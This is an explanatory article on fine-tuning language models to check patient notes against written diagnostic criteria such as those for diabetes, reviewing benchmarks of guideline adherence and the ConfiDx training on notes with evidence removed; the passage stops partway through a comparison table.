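# Fine-tuning language models to follow clinical diagnostic criteria, and whether the skill carries over to new diseases

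## Diagnostic criteria and how a patient is checked against them

Fine-tuning a language model to follow clinical diagnostic criteria means training it further to compare a patient's record with the written conditions for a disease and draw only the conclusion those conditions allow. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a vast body of text, which lets it answer questions. Such models can often suggest likely diseases from a description of a patient. Clinicians also do a narrower task, in which they check the record against the criteria for a suspected disease item by item and say when it does not yet contain enough to decide. Several research groups have trained models to do this. Nobody can label patient notes for every disease, so the value of the training depends heavily on whether the skill carries over to diseases that were not in the training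 notes.

### What the criteria are and who writes them

Diagnostic criteria are written conditions that a patient's symptoms, examination signs or test results must meet before a diagnosis is considered established. Professional bodies write them, usually through committees of specialists. According to *Diagnostic criteria*, a glossary entry from NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, some criteria are broad because the disease looks different from person to person, while for other diseases a single genetic test can confirm the diagnosis.

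Diabetes is a convenient example because its criteria are short. The American Diabetes Association's Professional Practice Committee (2025), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, gives four routes to the diagnosis in people who are not pregnant:

- an A1C of 6.5% or more (A1C is the share of haemoglobin with glucose bound to it, and reflects roughly the past two to three months);
- a fasting plasma glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, after at least eight hours without calories;
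- a plasma glucose of 200 mg/dL or more two hours after a standard 75-gram glucose drink;
- a random plasma glucose of 200 mg/dL or more in someone with classic symptoms, such as heavy urination (polyuria), constant thirst (polydipsia) and unexplained weight loss, or in a hyperglycaemic crisis, a medical emergency caused by very high blood glucose.

For the first three routes, the diagnosis needs two abnormal results unless the high blood glucose is unequivocal. The results can come from two different tests or from the same test on two occasions.

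These criteria fill one table in the *Standards of Care in Diabetes*, a much longer document that the committee updates at least once a year. The *Standards* is a clinical guideline, meaning a set of recommendations on diagnosis and care that may include diagnostic criteria along with much else. When the American Diabetes Association (2025) announced the current edition, it led with new recommendations on technology, obesity drugs and nutrition. A model can therefore train on a lot of guideline text but see very little of the diagnostic criteria.

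Classification criteria look like diagnostic criteria, but their purpose is to select patients for research. A drug trial needs participants who clearly have the disease and resemble one another, so classification criteria favour avoiding false positives and leave out many people with unusual or partial forms. Johnson, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Recommended Methods for Development of Disease Classification and Response Criteria*, explain how the American College of Rheumatology develops such criteria and state that it does not support their use for diagnosis. The College used to endorse diagnostic criteria as well, but according to its *Criteria* page it no longer does. Using classification criteria to diagnose patients leads to errors. In axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, *MRI in axial spondyloarthritis* reports that roughly a fifth of the people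 who fulfil the classification criteria do not have the disease, and roughly a fifth of those who have it do not fulfil the criteria.

Disease codes are even further from the criteria. A code is the short label, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, that hospital staff attach to an admission for billing and statistics. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, the US rules for the year starting October 2026, a clinician's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, regardless of the clinical criteria behind that statement. A coded diagnosis therefore records what a clinician concluded, and researchers have to read the notes to find out whether they support that conclusion. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026), reviewers did this for 1,568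 admissions, checking them against the American Diabetes Association's criteria.

Criteria do not replace judgement. In *Approach to Clinical Case Formulation*, part of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association warns that it is not sufficient to "simply check off the symptoms" when diagnosing a mental disorder. Checking a patient against the criteria is one part of a diagnosis, and it is an attractive part to train a model on because it has the clearest right and wrong answers.

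### How criteria combine their items

The strictest form of criteria requires every condition to be met. For example, a random glucose test supports a diabetes diagnosis only if the reading is high and the patient also has symptoms or a hyperglycemic crisis.

Other criteria require a minimum number of findings from a list. The 1982 criteria for systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease that can affect many organs, required any four of 11 equally weighted items. Points scores allow findings to have different weights. The 2010 criteria for rheumatoid arthritis assign points to each finding and require a total of at least six. SOFA, the organ-failure score used in intensive care, adds up points in a similar way. The lupus and rheumatoid arthritis sets are classification criteria, but diagnostic criteria use the same logic.

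An exclusion rules out a diagnosis when a particular finding is present. For example, the criteria for acute liver failure require that the patient has no history of cirrhosis, because a patient with long-standing cirrhosis who suddenly worsens has a different condition with different treatment. Other exclusions apply only to a single item. The 2019 lupus criteria do not count a fever towards the total if an infection explains it better. Johnson and colleagues also describe entry criteria and sufficient criteria. An entry criterion must be met before anything else counts, such as a positive antinuclear antibody test in the 2019 lupus criteria. A sufficient criterion is enough on its own. In systemic sclerosis, thickened skin on the fingers of both hands that extends past the knuckles earns nine points, which meets the threshold of nine.

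Published criteria usually mix these forms. The diabetes rules allow a diagnosis by any of four routes. One route has two required parts, and a confirmation rule applies to the other three. Pregnancy is handled separately.

### The steps of a check

The reader, human or machine, first has to find the relevant evidence. This is hard because hospital notes are long and mix current findings with old ones. The Boston notes used to train ConfiDx, a set of diagnostic models introduced in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), average about 1,640 words each.

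The next step is to match the evidence in the patient's notes to the criteria. Notes rarely repeat a criterion's wording. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reader has to recognise a patient's "10-month history of polyuria with a 15 kg decrease in body weight" as the classic symptoms of diabetes. The reader then judges each criterion as met if the record shows the required finding, unmet if the record shows that the finding is absent or the value falls short, and undocumented if the record does not settle the question.

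The fourth step combines the judgements under the rule, and the third value makes this less obvious than ordinary yes-or-no logic.

| Form of rule | Satisfied when | Fails when | Undetermined when |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions required | every condition is met | any condition is unmet | none is unmet, but at least one is undocumented |
| At least four of 11 | four or more are met | met and undocumented items together number fewer than four | fewer than four are met, but the undocumented ones could make up the difference |
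| Score of six or more | points from met items reach six | even full points for every undocumented item would leave the total below six | the undocumented items could carry the total to six |
| Exclusion | the record shows the excluding finding is absent | the excluding finding is present | the record does not settle it |

A patient who scores five points for rheumatoid arthritis but has no antibody test on file is undetermined, because a positive result would raise the total above the threshold of six. If every item has been assessed, the same score means the patient does not meet the criteria.

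The last step is to reach a conclusion or identify what information is missing. The two records below are for the same suspected disease, and neither is from a pregnant patient. The A1C values in the complete record come from the committee's example of a confirmed diagnosis.

| Item | Complete record | Incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| A1C of 6.5% or more | 7.0%, then 6.8% on repeat: met twice | 7.0%, no repeat: met once |
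| Fasting glucose | no result: undocumented | no result: undocumented |
| Two-hour glucose | no result: undocumented | no result: undocumented |
| Random glucose with symptoms or crisis | no result: undocumented | no result, and no mention of symptoms: undocumented |
| Two abnormal results | met | undocumented |
| Conclusion | diabetes established | not established; repeat the A1C or run another of the tests |

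The complete record also has gaps, but they don't matter because one confirmed route is enough. A checker that demanded every test would fail to diagnose some patients who meet the criteria. In the incomplete record, diabetes may well be the most likely explanation, and a clinician would probably say so, but the diagnosis is not established under the criteria. Results can also conflict. If the A1C is above its threshold and the fasting glucose is below, *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* directs the clinician to repeat the abnormal test. A second A1C of 6.5% or more then establishes diabetes, despite the normal fasting glucose.

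### Why "not documented" differs from "absent"

Suppose a record contains a single random glucose of 240 mg/dL and no sign of a hyperglycemic crisis. If the note records three weeks of polyuria and polydipsia, the patient meets the criteria for diabetes. If it records that the patient denies thirst, heavy urination and weight loss, the random glucose is not enough for a diagnosis, and the clinician needs one of the other tests. If the note does not mention symptoms, the next step is to ask the patient. A reader who treats the omission as a denial will skip that question, while one who assumes the patient has the symptoms that usually accompany such a glucose level will diagnose diabetes without the required evidence.

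When a patient denies having a symptom, that is also a finding. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) count denials this way in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, which tests models that interview patients before an appointment. When a simulated patient with chest tightness picks shortness of breath from a list of five symptoms, their procedure records one symptom as present and four as absent. The four absences can help rule out diseases, but a note that never mentioned those symptoms could not be used that way.

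Likewise, a laboratory test that nobody ordered should not be counted as negative, and even a negative result may rule out only one of several ways to meet the criteria. Diabetes tests, for example, differ widely in how many cases they catch. According to *Triglycerides, Glucose Metabolism, and Type 2 Diabetes*, the A1C threshold identifies about 30% of people with diabetes, the fasting glucose threshold about 46% and the two-hour glucose threshold about 90%.

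Gaps of this kind are common. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information. Clinicians also leave out negative findings they consider unimportant, so when a record doesn't mention a finding, that is sometimes weak evidence that it was absent, and researchers have to decide how to treat such omissions. The Madrid reviewers did not accept a documented diagnosis of diabetes, or a prescription for glucose-lowering drugs, without qualifying laboratory values in the record. Some patients being treated for diabetes could therefore be counted as not having it, which Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues acknowledge by calling their standard conservative. Zhou and colleagues use terms more loosely, defining diagnostic uncertainty as criteria being "unmet due to insufficient evidence", so their "unmet" includes criteria that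 the three-way scheme would call undocumented.

### Training terms

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text. A model can recite the A1C threshold, probably because that collection includes guidelines and textbooks. *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a review by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), defines fine-tuning as adapting the pretrained model to a specific task with a smaller, task-specific dataset. An off-the-shelf model is one used as released, without further training on the task.

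Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. For criterion-following, the input might be the incomplete record above, and the output might be a judgement on each criterion, followed by the advice to repeat the A1C. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like this more likely.

Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called adapters, which correct the model's calculations at many points. The correction is "low-rank" because at each point it can change the calculations in only a few independent directions, so it takes few numbers to store. The ConfiDx models were trained with LoRA. Seo and colleagues also used it to fine-tune open models on about 3,000 interview dialogues. They found that the versions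 with 7 and 32 billion parameters then matched or passed GPT-4.1, the strongest of the eleven models in their main comparison.

Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same input. For example, if one answer diagnoses diabetes from a single A1C test and the other recommends repeating the test, training makes the second answer more likely and the first less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training favours the answers that score well. The scoring often follows a rubric, which is a checklist for grading answers. Rubrics are easy to confuse with diagnostic criteria because both list conditions to be met. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly combines the two methods by training a separate scoring model on people's preferences between answers, then using its scores to train the language model.

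### Recall, precision and F1

The Madrid study supplies a real table of counts. The index under test was the E11 code, and the reference was the diabetes criteria. Applying the study's rates to the region's 4.7 million discharges between 2016 and 2025 gives these approximate numbers:

| | Diabetes by the criteria | No diabetes by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Code present | 865,000 (true positives) | 53,000 (false positives) |
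| Code absent | 226,000 (false negatives) | 3,558,000 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 865,000 of the 918,000 coded admissions, or 94.2%. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of true cases found, here 865,000 of 1,091,000, or 79.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the lower figure, here 0.86. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. A hospital system that never coded anyone as diabetic would be right for about 77% of these discharges but would find no cases.

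For a criterion-following model, the "case" may be something other than a disease. In the ConfiDx work, a true positive is a note that has insufficient evidence and that the model correctly calls uncertain. F1 can be misleading in this setting. If half the notes in a test have insufficient evidence, a model that calls every note uncertain without checking anything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

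### Five kinds of generalisation

A trained model generalises when it performs well on material it was not trained on. How difficult this is depends on what is new. The easiest test uses new patients with the same diseases at the same hospital. A new hospital also brings different habits of writing and recording. In the ConfiDx data, for example, the Minnesota notes average 955 words and are much shorter than the Boston notes. A new disease, or unseen disease, has no cases in the fine-tuning data, although the pretraining data may have covered it at length. Zhou, Wang and colleagues test generalisation to new patients, new hospitals and new diseases separately, which many studies do not.

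The other two concern the rule itself. A new guideline is one whose rules were not used in fine-tuning. It may cover a familiar disease, for instance when a second professional body defines that disease differently. A changed version of a known criterion is a stricter test, because the model remembers the old rule and may apply it instead of the new one. For example, a patient with a negative antinuclear antibody test could still qualify under the 1982 lupus criteria by meeting four of the other ten items, but fails the entry criterion in the 2019 version. The thresholds for type 2 diabetes have not changed since at least 2016, so on recent records a model reciting from memory gives the same answers as one applying the written rule. To tell them apart, an experimenter could raise the A1C threshold to 7.5% in the written criteria and test the model on the patient with results of 7.0% and 6.8%.

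## Why medical training alone does not make models check criteria

A model trained on medical text can usually state the A1C threshold for diabetes. Zhou and colleagues argue that this knowledge does not lead a model to check patients against the threshold, and that developers have to train the checking separately. Their argument has four steps:

1. Clinicians learn to hold a suspected diagnosis to its written criteria, and to look for more evidence when a patient does not meet them.
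2. This habit is a professional preference, a way of working that goes beyond knowing the medical facts.
3. Pretraining on biomedical text and fine-tuning on common medical tasks do not generally give a model this preference.
4. Developers therefore need to train models to follow the criteria.

The word "preference" connects the problem to alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Alignment often relies on training with human preferences.

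The argument depends mostly on the third step. Zhou and colleagues observe that off-the-shelf models overestimate how much evidence a note contains. They attribute this to general-purpose training on simpler tasks, such as summarising text and answering questions. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible, because exam questions usually supply every fact needed to answer them, so a model trained on them rarely has to conclude that the evidence falls short. The third step also does not fully support the fourth, because if a model can check the criteria but tends to skip them, an instruction to go through them one by one might be enough.

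### Possible causes and how to separate them

A missing preference is only one reason why a model might diagnose a disease without the required evidence.

| Possible cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | the model can do the check but tends not to | ask for the check explicitly and see whether the errors disappear |
| Knowledge | the model does not remember the criteria | put the criteria in the prompt |
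| Reading | the model misses or misreads a finding in the record | replace the long record with a short, accurate list of findings |
| Combination | the model judges each item correctly but draws the wrong conclusion | supply the item judgements and ask only for the conclusion |
| Output format | the model reaches the right answer but writes it in a form the grader rejects | grade leniently and count format errors separately |

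Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment that largely removes the first two causes. They gave GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 published case reports, with the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked whether each report contained enough evidence. The models did not have to remember the criteria or decide on their own to use them, but their accuracy still averaged only 0.52, ranging from 0.45 to 0.65. Because the models did badly even when asked directly to check, the problem seems to go beyond preference. However, the test used only 20 case reports, so the best and worst models were four reports apart, and all five models date from early 2025 or before.

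In the same group's tests on hospital notes, the best off-the-shelf model with 70 billion parameters had an F1 of only 0.10 for recognising insufficient evidence. These tests are harder to interpret because the model also had to work out which disease to consider.

### Early tests on hospital patients

The early finding that models neglect guidelines comes from *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). The study used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain who had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The model received the history of each patient's illness, then had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to diagnose.

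The guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98% of patients, while OASST and WizardLM, also built on Llama 2, did so for 88% and 64%. No model consistently ordered every necessary category of laboratory test. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, a basic test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of the cases that called for them.

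Some failures were more basic. Hager and colleagues showed the models laboratory results next to their reference ranges and asked whether each was low, normal or high. WizardLM correctly classified 24% of the high results, and Llama 2 Chat 27% of the low ones. A model that cannot tell whether a number is above the limit printed beside it cannot reliably apply a criterion with a threshold, even if it tries to. The models also broke the required format about once every two to four patients when requesting an action.

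The study provides little evidence about medical training. Its two medical models, Clinical Camel and Meditron, did not diagnose significantly better overall than the general models when given all the information. Hager and colleagues left both medical models out of the guideline tests because they could not follow the multi-step task's instructions. Doctors outperformed the five models by 16 to 25 percentage points on a sample of 80 patients, but all five models came from the Llama 2 generation, which later models have far surpassed.

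### Recognising a guideline and applying it

Later benchmarks test guideline use more directly, though most of their questions concern treatment and next steps as well as diagnosis. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 55 decision trees, covering 17 cancers, from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US organisation that writes cancer guidelines. Each route through a tree is a series of patient findings that ends in a recommended action. Language models wrote a patient description for each route, and the question asked for the next step, with all the endpoints of that tree as answer options. Filtering for quality reduced 16,000 questions to 7,747.

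The models saw the patient description without the tree, so they had to recall the guideline and apply it. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 25 models, at 64.4%. The five medical models scored between 17.0% and 46.8%, and four of them did worse than Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small general model that scored 42.4%. The medical models may have done poorly more because of their age than their training. Most were built on older base models such as Llama 2, which Li and colleagues did not test for comparison.

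In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models on the text of the 55 decision trees, then tested them without the trees in the prompt. Most improved only slightly, although Meditron-7B nearly doubled its very low score. Putting the relevant tree in the prompt generally helped much more. Meditron-70B, for example, went from 0.23 to 0.46 on a version of accuracy that gives more weight to questions with more options. The best score with a tree supplied was 78%. Missing knowledge therefore explains some of the errors, but models also made mistakes even when given the relevant tree. The small gain from training on guideline text supports the argument of Zhou and colleagues that exposure to the text is not enough, although 55 trees is a very small training set.

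Some of the errors may also come from the questions. In one published example, the question is which consolidation therapy is appropriate, but the patient description already includes the answer, a plan to give arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. Of the six people who rated the clinical quality of an initial 500 questions, one was a medical student and the others came from biology, bioengineering or population health.

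In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether models know guidelines separately from whether they use them. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation between a clinician and a patient around each one. In the detection task, the model read the whole conversation, including the clinician's use of the recommendation, and had to identify the recommendation and the title of its guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician used the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply.

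| Model | Recommendation identified | Guideline title identified | Recommendation followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

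Every model identified recommendations more often than it followed them. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B identified almost the same share, yet GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. Tan and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. However, the detection task shows the model the recommendation, and a model could recognise advice it is shown without being able to recall it. Missing knowledge could therefore still explain some of the gap.

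The gap was larger for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly lead to death or severe harm. All eight models identified these more often than recommendations in general but followed them less often. A language model graded the replies, and its agreement with clinicians ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 across tasks on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader was sometimes too lenient. In one case, the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for a rare eye cancer, but the grader accepted a reply that mentioned immunotherapy only as a possible option.

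### Errors with the guideline supplied

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow guidelines when they don't have to recall the text. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, is built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. They used GPT-5.2 to turn each guideline into a decision tree, extract the routes through it and write a patient case for each route, which produced 42,353 cases. They tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases, always with the full guideline in the prompt.

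In one version of the test, the model received a complete case summary and had to write out its steps and final decision. In the other, it had to question a simulated patient, one question at a time, before deciding. Chen and colleagues scored the final decision and also compared the model's steps with the guideline's route. A second language model rated how well each pair of steps matched, from 0 to 1. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then lined up the two sequences in order, choosing the alignment with the lowest total mismatch. The pathway consistency cost is the average mismatch along that alignment:

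PCC = (1/K) × the sum of (1 − match score) over the K aligned pairs

Suppose the guideline has three steps and the model skips the middle one but gets the other two exactly right. The algorithm has to align the skipped step with one of the model's two steps, so the mismatches are 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 33%, and lower is better.

| Model | Cost, full summary | Correct decision, full summary | Correct decision, after questioning | Dialogues completed |
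|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6% | 65.1% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 26.6% | 95.4% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.4% | 66.7% | 35.1% | 98.9% |

Even the most accurate model got about a quarter of the decisions wrong, although the prompt contained both the guideline and the patient facts needed to apply it. Missing knowledge and irrelevant detail in hospital records therefore can't explain these errors, though the length of the guidelines might. When the 16 models had to ask for the patient facts, their accuracy fell by an average of about 41 percentage points. Formatting failures explain part of this drop for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, failed to complete a quarter of its dialogues in the required format. Such failures explain little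 of the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed almost all of its dialogues but reached the right decision in fewer than half.

The pathway cost is a less direct measure of criterion-following. It matched human judgements of which route was closer to the guideline in 90% of 200 comparisons, but it penalises extra steps and changes of order, and many diagnostic criteria have no set order. A clinician can look at the fasting glucose before or after the A1C and reach the same valid diagnosis. These penalties may explain why two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had different pathway costs, 50.2% for the version trained to reason at length and 34.3% for the other, although both were 63.0% accurate.

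### Combining findings into a diagnosis

A model may recognise all the relevant findings and still fail to combine them. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving 13 models 448 clinical indicators from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and asking whether the patient had a particular disease. The test covered 200 diseases.

It also included difficult pairs of patients. In some pairs, the patients had similar findings but only one had the disease, and in others, both had the disease but their findings were very different. A model got credit only if it was right about both patients, so random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o did best on the pairs with similar findings, with 37%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored only 20%. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did best on the pairs with different findings, with 40%.

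Yu and colleagues then classified 128,904 wrong answers by the explanations the models gave. In 34%, the model noticed individual clues but did not combine them. In 23%, it gave findings the wrong weight, and in another 23% it confused the disease with the patient's other conditions. The remaining 20% were biomarker omissions, in which the model mentioned an important biomarker, such as a laboratory value, but ignored it in the final decision. The two medical models had the lowest proportion of biomarker omissions and the highest proportion of failures to combine evidence. Yu and colleagues conclude that recognising biomarkers and combining evidence are separate skills.

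This fits the idea that medical training teaches facts more reliably than it teaches their use. However, the percentages show only what share of each model's errors falls into each of the four types. If a model stops ignoring biomarkers, its other errors make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B was more accurate than GPT-4o on single cases (52% against 48%). Yu and colleagues also report that medical pretraining makes models more consistent across pairs, but their results only partly support this. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B had the best combined score by a small margin, while the other medical model, MedReason-8B, scored below GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B.

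SUP-MIMIC is also an imperfect test of criterion-following because its correct answers are disease codes assigned for the hospital stay, while its evidence comes only from the first day. If the decisive test came back on the third day, a model that strictly followed the criteria would answer that the diagnosis was not yet established and be marked wrong.

Most models tended to say the disease was absent. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly identified 50% of patients with the disease and 85% of those without it. Zhou and colleagues found that models erred in the other direction, too readily accepting that a diagnosis had enough support. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, so it is hard to attribute these failures to a general preference for reaching a diagnosis.

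### Medical models compared with general ones

The fairest way to measure the effect of medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it was built on. In such comparisons, medical models usually score higher on broad medical benchmarks. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 61 models, including six recent medical models, on 30 benchmarks and found that the medical models outperformed their base models on nearly every measure. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark, reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B.

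A newer general model can still do better than a specialised one. In the same survey, Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average score. In the tests by Warner and colleagues, general models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 ranked highest. The weak results of Meditron and Clinical Camel on older benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to what medical training can do today. The gains on broad benchmarks also do not show that medical models check criteria, because most of the tasks reward the right answer however the model reached it.

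Results on guideline tasks are mixed. Chen and colleagues compared Baichuan-M3, a medical model, with Qwen3-235B, the general model it is based on. Baichuan-M3 was less accurate when the models were given the guideline and the full case (66.7% versus 75.8%), but more accurate when they had to question the patient (35.1% versus 26.6%). The second result may come from practice on a similar task, since its developers had trained it specifically for clinical questioning. Its pathway cost was slightly worse in both versions of the task.

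These results may be mixed because medical training mainly improves a model's recall. *MedMeta* (2026) tested whether models could write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. When the models had to rely on memory, automated graders rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than those of Gemma, its general counterpart. When both models had the source material, neither the graders nor human experts found a significant difference. Checking criteria that are already in the prompt resembles the second condition, so extra medical knowledge might add little.

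Medical training can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, which matters because checking criteria means following written rules. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. This raised the win rate of the Qwen2.5-based models against a much larger general model about 3.5-fold. But they had to merge models to restore instruction-following, and the merged versions were wordier and sometimes mixed languages. Warner and colleagues also found that medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore format instructions, and had to adjust their grading to avoid marking correct answers wrong.

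Training on a specific diagnostic task can help where general medical knowledge does not. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) reports that several small medical models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, outperformed the best general model tested after being fine-tuned to assign diagnosis labels. When models could list ten candidates, the average improvement was nearly ten points on a version of F1 that gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight. However, assigning a label does not require checking the criteria.

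### Newer general models and better prompts

General models have become considerably better at applying guidelines. In Tan and colleagues' conversations, the gap between recommendations identified and recommendations followed was 41 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was no better at identifying recommendations. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so some of this progress may come from medical examples, but the result shows that a general-purpose model can narrow the gap. The strongest models that Chen and colleagues tested were available by May 2026 and still made many errors when given the guideline, though later models may well do better.

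Some researchers go further and argue that a general model with good prompts needs no medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that support this view. The first introduced Medprompt, which selects worked examples similar to the question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines several answers after shuffling the options. With Medprompt, a general model matched or exceeded specialised medical models on standard benchmarks. In the second, Ray and colleagues found that fine-tuning for clinical question answering helped little once the general model had comparable help from prompts.

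Yuan and colleagues' own results were more modest. They gave seven models descriptions of seizures and asked where in the brain each seizure began. Adding similar labelled examples and changing the order of the options raised the scores of six models, but only one improved significantly in a case-by-case comparison of its answers with and without these changes. A simple program that found the most similar description and copied its label scored 55.7 out of 100, and about 50 after the researchers grouped duplicates together. Examples in a prompt can therefore help by nearly giving away the answer, as well as by showing the model how to reason.

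Prompting is easier to defend as an alternative to general medical training than to the training Zhou and colleagues propose, in which a model practises deciding whether the evidence in a note satisfies the criteria. Standard medical benchmarks seldom test that decision, so a high score does not show that a prompted model can make it. However, Zhou and colleagues gave the commercial models no worked examples, which probably made prompting look less effective than it could be. It would be fairer to give a current general model the criteria and several complete checks as examples, then compare it with a fine-tuned model on the same evidence-complete and evidence-incomplete notes.

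## Training on patient notes with evidence removed

Zhou and colleagues trained the four ConfiDx models to judge whether a hospital note contains enough evidence for a diagnosis. This training requires many notes that fall short of the criteria, each reliably labeled with what it lacks. Hospitals do not label their notes this way, so the researchers took real notes, marked the evidence that satisfied the criteria for each patient's disease, and deleted some of it from half of the notes.

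*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of whether models notice omissions in clinical notes, explains that such tests need notes in which a named fact is certainly absent. It reports finding no public collection of such notes. Researchers can create them by deleting the fact from existing notes, provided that it is not repeated elsewhere in the same note.

### How the researchers made the notes

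The training notes came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from nearly 300,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Zhou and colleagues chose three specialties linked to major causes of death in the US: endocrinology (hormonal disease), cardiology and hepatology (liver disease). They listed the diseases in each specialty by code, then dropped those without clear diagnostic criteria, those with fewer than two rules, and those that were never the primary diagnosis in the selected notes. Of the 18 diseases left, they used 12 for training and set aside six with few notes to test the models on unseen diseases. Because of this selection, the results apply to diseases whose criteria are explicit enough to check item by item.

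The researchers collected the criteria by hand from professional guidelines, such as the American Diabetes Association's criteria for type 1 diabetes and the American Heart Association's for heart attacks. They also deleted the current diagnosis from each note, along with details of medication and discharge that could reveal it, such as an insulin prescription for a patient with diabetes.

Marking the passages that supported each criterion in more than 24,000 long notes by hand would have taken too long, so a multi-agent framework (a group of language-model programs that work together) did most of the marking. People annotated a sample of the notes so that the researchers could measure how closely the programs' annotations matched human ones.

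In half of the notes, the researchers then masked part of the evidence and changed the label to "insufficient information". Medical experts reviewed the masked notes to make sure the diagnosis had not changed. For example, a note about acute liver failure still had to suggest that diagnosis without establishing it.

For the label to be correct, the remaining evidence must also fail to satisfy the criteria. If a record contains two raised A1C results and a raised fasting glucose, for example, deleting the fasting glucose still leaves diabetes established, because the two A1C results are enough. The expert review, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, addressed whether the diagnosis had changed, not whether the remaining evidence met the criteria. If some masked notes still met them, the error would affect both training and testing, since the same procedure produced both sets of labels.

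The dataset had 24,367 notes on 12 diseases, of which 12,183 were evidence-incomplete. The researchers randomly divided it into 17,057 notes for training, 2,436 for validation (checking progress during development) and 4,874 for testing, keeping the one-to-one balance in each part. They describe splitting the data by note rather than by patient, so if the dataset included several admissions for the same person, that person's notes could be in both the training and test sets, making the test slightly easier.

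### The four tasks in one case

Each training example had a note, an instruction and the desired answer. The researchers split the work into four tasks, each with its own instruction: name the disease, list the evidence for it, decide whether that evidence is enough, and, if not, explain what is missing.

A case of acute liver failure, one of the twelve trained diseases, illustrates all four. Zhou and colleagues published the reference answers alongside those that LLaMA-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, gave before and after training.

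| Task | Reference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | acute liver failure | severe metabolic acidosis | acute liver failure |
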